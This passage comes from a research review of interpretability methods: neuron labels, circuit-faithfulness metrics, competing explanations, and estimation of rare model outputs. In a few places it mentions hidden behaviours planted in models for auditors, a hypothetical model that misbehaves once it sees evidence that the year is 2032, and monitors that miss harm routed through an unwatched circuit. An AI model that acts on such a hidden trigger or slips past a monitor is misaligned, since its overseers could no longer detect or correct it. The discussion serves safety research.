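A more quantitative study, Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This *mixture-of-experts* model contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. On every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter little, people can ignore most of the cases in which a neuron's behaviour is hard to describe. But the loss is an average, and a few unusual inputs might still depend heavily on weak activations.

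Next, they grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier parts of the network drove them and which later parts used them. They call each group a *mode*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. A label that mentioned only Colorado would usually work, but it would fail in the kind of unusual case that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.

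AI agents then ran experiments and wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. For example, a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah.

In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Vague or mistaken descriptions would be unlikely to work that well, so these results are good evidence that people can understand many of a network's parts.

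Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest 3% of activations on each side. Oikarinen and Weng's earlier paper, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its effect, and that the inputs causing lower activations are often very different from those causing the highest. The studies may disagree because they looked at different networks, or because "highest" covers a different range in each. Another earlier paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, certain combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

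Even if every neuron has an accurate label, a network might still use superposition, with combinations of neurons representing things that no label mentions. Cammarata acknowledges that nobody knows how much these combinations matter.

### From neurons to behaviour

People can sometimes understand a neuron more easily from what it adds than from what triggers it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but an automatic description of what activates it doesn't include the name.

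Shone and Dunlap also studied how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before it got a fact wrong, which fits the view that no single neuron holds a fact. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people can apparently understand some of how they interact to recall it, as well as the individual neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the research lab Transluce, built a method that traces circuits directly through neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse circuit can still have too many parts for a person to read.

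inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how large that number is. The study took 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep on a token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, as in Goodfire's test. These are the results for four families of models that don't use experts:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
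| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so a person following the computation would have more to read. Reading 286,000 labels for a single token would take about 79 hours at one second each, and those labels don't cover the connections between neurons or what the attention heads do.

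Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when the count includes an expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

A person may not need to read every active neuron to answer a question. Many neurons may have closely related functions, and a program could group them or pick out the few that matter for one decision. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Neurons were also better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

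### "Less than 0.01%"

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting on the reaction to Cammarata's essay. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

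Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may measure different things. Cammarata estimates the share of neurons whose function a person can name. Hilton may mean the share of a model's computation that anyone can explain from start to finish. If so, both could be roughly right, because someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how the neurons together produce an output. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a computation has been explained, so the 0.01% is best taken as an expert's judgement.

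Potts's complaint was stronger in October than it is now, because the Goodfire paper that followed tested its descriptions by prediction, which goes well beyond a hunch about the parts. The paper does much less to answer Hilton, because it explains little about how hundreds of thousands of parts combine. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far and that his results are not a full solution.

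### Concepts that people have to learn

All these audits test whether a neuron matches something that people can already name. A network might also use a concept that people don't have yet but might be able to learn.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind tested this in chess. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may use concepts that the best players lack. Kim had grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero by solving chess puzzles instead of reading explanations. She drew on the principle from education that people learn best from problems slightly beyond what they can do alone.

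Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the grandmasters got better at the puzzles. Their comments suggested that they had also grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to tell how fully. Getting better at a puzzle shows that a player can use a concept, but the player may still be unable to explain it. Practice could also account for part of the improvement, and comparing these players with others who solved ordinary puzzles would show how much.

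Even so, the result weakens the argument that a mechanism nobody can label today is beyond human understanding. The result may not extend far beyond chess. Grandmasters have spent their lives on the game, its positions make natural exercises, and anyone can check whether a move is good. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists want to be able to explain their methods to one another.

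Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who applies AI to physics, expects that computers will fairly soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. If he is right, people might be able to follow every piece and every link between the pieces, even if no one could hold the whole solution in mind.

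### What would change people's minds

Better labels for ordinary text probably won't persuade the sceptics. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory should predict what a model will do in new situations better than someone who has only read the prompt. It suggests testing Goodfire's methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, and random patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Hilton and Nanda would have a good reason to reconsider if people could predict a large model's behaviour on such inputs with neuron descriptions but not without them. The reason would be stronger if the amount people had to read stayed about the same as models grew.

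Optimists should lose confidence if the labels fail when someone else checks them. inneratom-ai is planning a study of the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. The result will be hard to interpret unless the study fixes its cut-off for weak activations, and its rule for what counts as one job, before anyone looks at the neurons. Cammarata also can't yet explain 2–4% of poles. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or about 2.7 million poles, so at least 50,000 would remain unexplained if the same percentages applied there. Those poles may contribute little, but they would matter a great deal if ablating them removed a dangerous behaviour that the readable neurons couldn't account for.

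## Do the searches find the mechanism the model really uses?

A search program returns whatever scores well on the measure its developers chose. People who can read the result have another way to catch mistakes, which is to ask whether the parts make sense together and what else should be true if the explanation is right. Wang and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to predict that repeating the right name would confuse GPT-2. Nobody can do this with a thousand unlabelled edges. Anyone who gives up readable explanations, as ARC is willing to do, has to rely on tests alone and probably won't notice a mistake that passes them.

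### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In the paper about the dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Either part alone would be enough to produce the same output.

The most common test of a circuit is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define it as

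$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between two logits. Its value is $m(N)$ for the full network, $m(C)$ after ablating everything outside the circuit $C$, and $m(\varnothing)$ after ablating everything. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full network. In the example, let $m$ be the output when $X = 1$, and let ablating a part set it to 0. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ then all score 1, so we can't tell from faithfulness which one describes the network.

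Wang and colleagues therefore used two more tests. For *completeness*, the circuit and the network must react in the same way to damage. The difference

$$|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)\,|$$

should be small for every group of parts $K$ that one could remove from the circuit. If we remove $A$, the circuit $\{A\}$ outputs 0 but the network still outputs 1, so this circuit is incomplete.

For *minimality*, every part $v$ of the circuit must matter in some situation. There has to be a group $K$ of other parts in the circuit for which

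$$|\,m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)\,|$$

is large. Removing $A$ from $\{A, B\}$ changes nothing while $B$ is there. Once $B$ is gone, removing $A$ changes the output from 1 to 0, so $A$ belongs in the circuit. Only $\{A, B\}$ passes all three tests.

Completeness is the most useful of these tests for finding what a search has left out, but nobody can check it fully on a circuit of realistic size. The 26 heads of the name circuit form about 67 million groups, and the 1,041 edges of the CodeLlama circuit form about $10^{313}$. Researchers can test only some of these groups, and a random sample can miss failures that a targeted search finds, as happened with the name circuit.

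### The choice of ablation

Even a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method of ablation. They then retested the name circuit, which had a published faithfulness of 87%. The score rose substantially when they ablated single edges instead of whole heads, and fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every position in the sentence. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

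The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full network's margin for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total margin by the network's gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Dividing separately for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the totals. Miller and colleagues found that the average also hid large differences between sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

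Miller and colleagues don't think one kind of ablation is always right, because different kinds test different things. With zeroing, the circuit has to include whatever makes the network predict a name next, whereas with an average over similar sentences it only has to include what determines which name. When developers choose an ablation for a search that maximises faithfulness, they therefore partly define the task that the search finds a circuit for, perhaps without meaning to.

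### The benchmark and its latest results

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues removes some of this freedom. Every method gets the same tasks, models and replacement inputs. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, and two scores summarise how faithfulness changes with size:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

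$C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the network's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards methods for finding parts that help with the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the rest, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect copy of the model, but CMD is 0.5.

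In the first results, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average on both measures. Its CMD on the name task in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Entrants in a competition later that year improved on these results by combining several methods, or by dropping edges that raised the score on some samples and lowered it on others (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). None of their methods was best on both measures.

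The scores kept improving in 2026. Arora and colleagues' method for tracing circuits through neurons had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects for the way gradients change along the path from one activation to another. Plain gradients underestimated the effect of one head in the name circuit by a factor of 4.4. In five of six settings, the correction gave better CPR and CMD than attribution patching with or without integrated gradients. In September, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported first place on the public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6.

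The last score, 5.6, is less impressive than it looks, because an exact copy of the model would score 1. It means that the circuits favour the right answer, on average, 5.6 times as strongly as the model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 that lower the right name's logit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of the new method's lead came from favouring the right answer more strongly than the model does in this way. On their own tasks, the method had the highest CPR of those they compared and also the worst CMD.

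Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed a competing method, but the definition of CPR itself shows that it rewards overshoot. Mueller and colleagues intended CPR for finding the parts of a model that help with a task. A high score may be good evidence that a circuit contains those parts, but it is poor evidence that the circuit works the way the model does.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test a search more directly on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". When Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC and two other searches on the transformer compiled from it, all three seemed to miss a connection.

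Miller and colleagues found that the missing connection carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the one from another input therefore changes nothing, although zeroing it breaks the network. The searches had used replacement, while the supposedly correct answer was based on zeroing. With the same ablation for both, all three searches recovered the circuit perfectly.

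Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so Mueller and colleagues trained a transformer to perform the name task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random edge inside that circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing scores about 0.5. The table compares these scores with CMD on the name task in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Finds the planted circuit (1 is best) | CMD in GPT-2 small (0 is best) |
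|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each edge gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but was worse than random at finding the planted circuit. Attribution patching with average values did well on the planted circuit, but its circuits matched GPT-2 much less closely. The comparison is limited because the columns describe different networks, there is only one planted circuit, and patching each edge is so slow that the researchers used fewer examples for it. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the mechanism.

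*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes a closer comparison by running each search method 30 times on each task and comparing circuits of the same size from the same method. Even among these, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes did worse on test data. In those cases, someone choosing by faithfulness would have discarded a better circuit that the search had already found.

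### Many explanations that all pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a program to list every circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every way of removing parts from this network and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time.

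They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. They found 45,543 descriptions that fitted the circuits' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit. There are so many because a neuron outputs a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. It computes OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and AND if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. Each choice fits the neuron but gives a different account of the algorithm.

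The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network, all with perfect scores.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations built from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were left over. The problem also appeared in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

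Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit give the right answers by itself, which $A$ or $B$ can also do. The completeness test might rule out many of the 85 circuits, so these results are less worrying than if all of them had passed it. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their small networks, but they say someone needs to show why the problem would disappear.

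*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied two ways of scoring edges to larger models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, on ten tasks. The top 200 edges from each method typically had about 118 in common. Chance would produce an overlap of about 20 at most, so both methods were picking up something real. But about 80 edges in each list were missing from the other. The paper suggests that the model has several sets of parts that can do the same work, though mistakes by either method would also produce this difference.

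### Why a program can't check every circuit

GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges form about $10^{9633}$ possible circuits, too many to list. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many versions of the search problem, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find the best circuit in every case in a reasonable time. This holds even for networks made only of MLP layers. For many of these versions, no algorithm can find an answer guaranteed to be close to the best in a reasonable time either.

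These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to search. Better search programs, including ones that AI systems write, may also find good circuits most of the time. But failing to find a smaller circuit, or a different one that works equally well, is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The dead-salmon problem, in which a method gives plausible results on a network with random weights, affects circuit searches as well as probes. The problem weakens the case for relying on human judgement, since people can find an explanation plausible even when there is nothing to explain.

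Méloux and colleagues propose a simple control. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well its explanation fits, as $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then apply it to $B$ copies of the network with random weights and record the scores $T_1, \ldots, T_B$. The estimated probability that a random network would do at least as well is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

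With 20 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which still pass on information about the words in a review. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on the random copies. The test sometimes confirms that a network has learned something. For example, the later layers of Pythia-160M contained more information about the locations of places than layers with random weights did.

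A different control keeps the trained network and compares the circuit with random circuits. Shi and colleagues developed formal tests of this kind in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) and applied them to six known circuits. The circuits built into a network by hand passed the tests, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

Such controls can rule out luck, but they can't show that a circuit is complete. If the network with two copies of $X$ also had a thousand parts that did nothing, $A$ alone would beat nearly every random circuit of the same size, even though it is only half of the mechanism.

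### Matching a network to an algorithm

Other tests check the steps of an explanation as well as the final answer. One is *causal scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022. If a part of the network tracks only which name came first, as an explanation might claim, then we should be able to replace its activation with one from any sentence that begins with the same name without changing the behaviour. The test makes all the replacements that the explanation allows and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

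In its strict form, the test treats every path through the network separately. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options at each of the 12 layers, or about $10^{17}$ paths in total. Miller and colleagues say the test is often impractical for this reason.

*Causal abstraction* asks whether a network and an algorithm respond in the same way when someone changes one of their intermediate steps. Mueller and colleagues use the sum 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one. If we replace the carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm answers 32 instead of 42. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain part of the network's activations holds the carry. Copying that part from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should make the network answer 32 too. *Interchange intervention accuracy*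 is the share of such swaps for which the two agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \text{algorithm}(b_i, c_i) = \text{network}(b_i, c_i) \,\right]$$

Here $b_i$ is the original input, $c_i$ is the input that supplies the new value, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers match.

The carry may be spread over many neurons, so researchers apply an *alignment map* $\phi$ to the activation, swap some of the resulting numbers, and undo the map. They usually require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, if a network solves a task and a few assumptions hold, some map will match it perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. Passing the test is then very little evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

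The most important assumption is that the activations still contain all the information about the input. In effect, the map can then carry out the algorithm itself, using the network only to pass information along. It can reconstruct the input, work out the algorithm's variable and, after the swap, write whatever activation will make the rest of the network give the required answer.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps and tested them on new examples. On the name task, the maps reached 100% accuracy for Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only when the model had finished training. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test more informative, but the test will then miss any variable that the network stores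 non-linearly. There is good evidence that networks store some variables this way, and nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map to allow.

The same issue affects the benchmark, which also scores methods for locating variables. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. In the 2025 competition, a non-linear method raised average accuracy in Llama 3.1 from 75% to 83% for one variable, the continent a city is on. A much less flexible version scored 84%, so the extra flexibility probably didn't cause most of the gain, but further controls would be needed to rule this out.

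### Predictions the search hasn't seen

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts things that played no part in finding it. A simple check is to find a circuit on one version of a task and test it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures the loss as

$$f(C_i, D_i) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit from version $i$ and $D_j$ is the test data for version $j$. DeepMind's study of Chinchilla is a warning here, since the components it found worked less well after a small change in format.

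Researchers can also test whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Many tests make this impossible. Mueller and colleagues, for instance, leave out every example that the model gets wrong when they score methods for locating variables. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead examines right and wrong answers separately. In one set of 1,119 science questions, Llama got 211 wrong. The wrong answers may matter more for safety, because people want to know in advance when a model will fail.

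New interventions can reveal more about whether an explanation is right. In the example with two copies, suppose $X$ is 0 and a researcher sets $A$ to 1. The network outputs 1, but someone who thinks the circuit is just $B$ would predict 0, so this one intervention shows that their explanation is wrong. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which of the many possible interventions will distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one.

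### How networks combine rearrangements

In one well-studied case, researchers explained similar networks differently and later reconciled their explanations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as a single rearrangement. Several research teams trained small networks to output that single rearrangement when given the other two. Mathematicians call this operation multiplication in a group, and the networks are named after it.

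*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix (a table of numbers) and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that neurons sort the rearrangements into classes, such as those that put the same object first. Both papers supported their accounts with experiments.

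A simplified example shows how both can be partly right. We can write a rearrangement of five objects as a matrix with a row for each place and a column for each object, putting a 1 where an object ends up. The first row shows which object comes first. A neuron that reads this row uses part of the matrix and also sorts the rearrangements by their first object, into five classes of 24.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* combined the two ideas into a fuller explanation. The proofs described earlier, which worked for about half the networks, are based on it. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either older explanation alone, because both described real patterns in the weights but left out too much to prove that the network would give the right answers. Attempting a proof can reveal such a gap even if nobody can read the explanation it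 uses.

### Can several explanations be true?

One response to these problems is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so nobody needs to decide which is the real one. Méloux and colleagues say that someone who wants explanations only for prediction and control could treat circuits the same way.

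This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on everything people will use them for. In the paper about the dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues make the condition precise. They treat an explanation $e$ as a way of answering questions about a network and measure its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\left(q,\, S_e(q)\right) \right]$$

Here $q$ is a question together with its true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, $D$ measures the error, and $\mu$ is the weight given to each question. If all the questions are about the network's normal output, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all have no error. If some are about what happens when a person sets $A$ or $B$ by hand, only $\{A, B\}$ has no error. Preferring small circuits doesn't help, because it rules out $\{A, B\}$, which is the right answer, and can't choose between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$.

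Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which always give the same answers, two circuits may agree only in the cases somebody has tested. Suppose $A$ and $B$ can each lead a model to do something harmful. A team whose circuit contains only $A$ will expect the harm to stop when they disable $A$, but $B$ will keep it going. If some rare input activates $B$ without $A$, a monitor that watches only $A$ will miss the harm. People want explanations of dangerous models largely to answer questions about edits and rare inputs, and tests on ordinary prompts provide little evidence about either.

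Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one. A program could then check whether they all lead to the same answer to a new question and flag any disagreement. But it would have had to compare more than 45,000 explanations even for a network with six hidden neurons, and it couldn't list them all for a large model.

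## Do mechanistic estimates beat running the model?

One way to choose between explanations that fit the same evidence is to compare what they let us calculate. Under ARC's matching sampling principle, for example, an explanation must let a program make estimates at least as good as those from sampling. We can check whether an explanation meets this standard without reading it. So far, mechanistic estimates have clearly beaten sampling on wide networks with random weights. For rare outputs of trained language models, the best methods still depend on samples.

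### Rare outputs of small language models

*Low-probability estimation* means estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in a feasible number of runs. Wu and Hilton studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled English words, and picked target tokens that a model ranks first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The methods they tested could use only about 65,000 runs, in which plain sampling would almost never produce the target.

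Two of the four methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a new distribution $q$ that makes the target more common than the original distribution $p$ does, then correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \mathbb{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 when the model $M$ outputs the target $t$ and 0 otherwise. For example, a hit on an input that is 1,000 times as common under $q$ as under the original distribution counts as a thousandth of a hit. One version of the method adjusts the chance of each token separately, using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that work in combination.

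The remaining methods extrapolate from activations. A simple baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. *Quadratic logit decomposition* splits the final activation from each run into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the method then calculates how many would produce the target.

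Both kinds of importance sampling beat the quadratic method. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, concluded that black-box methods were ahead for the time being. "Black-box" is a loose label here, because importance sampling also uses gradients from inside the model.

The ranking depends partly on how researchers score the estimates. If the true probability is $P$ and the estimate is $\hat{P}$, Wu and Hilton's loss is

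$$\frac{P}{\hat{P}} - \ln \frac{P}{\hat{P}} - 1$$

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens because it hadn't found any input that produced them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

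Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this adjustment with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also added a method that approaches a rare event in stages. At each stage, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the target and generates new ones near them. Eight stages that each have a one-in-ten chance, for example, give a probability of one in 100 million. When the loss treated high and low estimates about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the quadratic method on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized low estimates heavily, the quadratic method did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone worried about missing a catastrophe might want.

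None of these methods is mechanistic in ARC's sense. Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target, and the activation methods start from activations recorded on sampled inputs. This matters in Wu and Hilton's example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash would take too much computation, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the hash as random gives a good estimate immediately.

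Hilton describes a similar problem with a model that behaves well until it is given convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write fake news articles that are convincing enough. Instead, they could randomise the details they are unsure about, so that a few of the possible articles would be. An estimator might then detect that three neurons respond to different details and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. It could estimate how often all three are active without anyone finding an article that activates them.

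### Passing a distribution through a network

A mechanistic estimator can start with a description of the whole input distribution and compute how each layer changes that description, without using any individual inputs.

A very small network shows how this works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network computes

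$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 0.8)$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. We want the average of $y$.

Mean propagation, the crudest approach, passes only averages forward. The average input is 0, and ReLU turns 0 into 0, so the method calculates that the last ReLU receives −0.8 and outputs 0. This estimate is badly wrong because the method ignores how much the inputs vary.

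We can do better by passing variances forward too. Each $h$ has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ and variance $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.341$. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent, their means and variances add, and the input to the last ReLU has mean $\mu \approx -0.002$ and standard deviation $\sigma \approx 0.826$. If that input were Gaussian (bell-shaped), the average of $y$ would be

$$\mu\, \Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\, \varphi(\mu/\sigma) \approx 0.328$$

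Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The exact answer is 0.332, so the error is about 0.0036. The variance of $y$ is about 0.34, so the typical error from $N$ samples is $\sqrt{0.34/N}$. Sampling therefore needs about 27,000 draws to be as accurate as this short calculation.

Covariances matter when units share inputs. If both hidden units take $x_1$ as input, they rise and fall together, and the exact average of $y$ is 0.461. An estimator that tracks their covariance gives 0.465, while one that assumes they are independent still gives 0.328.

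In the original example, the remaining error arises because $h_1 + h_2$ isn't Gaussian. The sum is never negative, and it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be negative about 17% of the time. The true distribution also has a longer right tail.

*Cumulants* describe such differences. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the second is its variance, and the third measures how lopsided its distribution is. There are also joint cumulants for several quantities, of which covariance is the simplest. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero. We can therefore start from the Gaussian answer and add corrections:

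| What the estimate includes | Average of $y$ |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.3283 |
| Also the direct effect of the third cumulant | 0.3285 |
| Also the direct effect of the fourth cumulant | 0.3120 |
| Also the effect of the third cumulant squared | 0.3304 |
| Exact answer | 0.3319 |

The third cumulant has little direct effect because the last ReLU cuts the distribution almost exactly at its mean. The next two corrections are much larger but nearly cancel, so the Gaussian estimate was good partly by luck. Including only one of these corrections makes the estimate worse.

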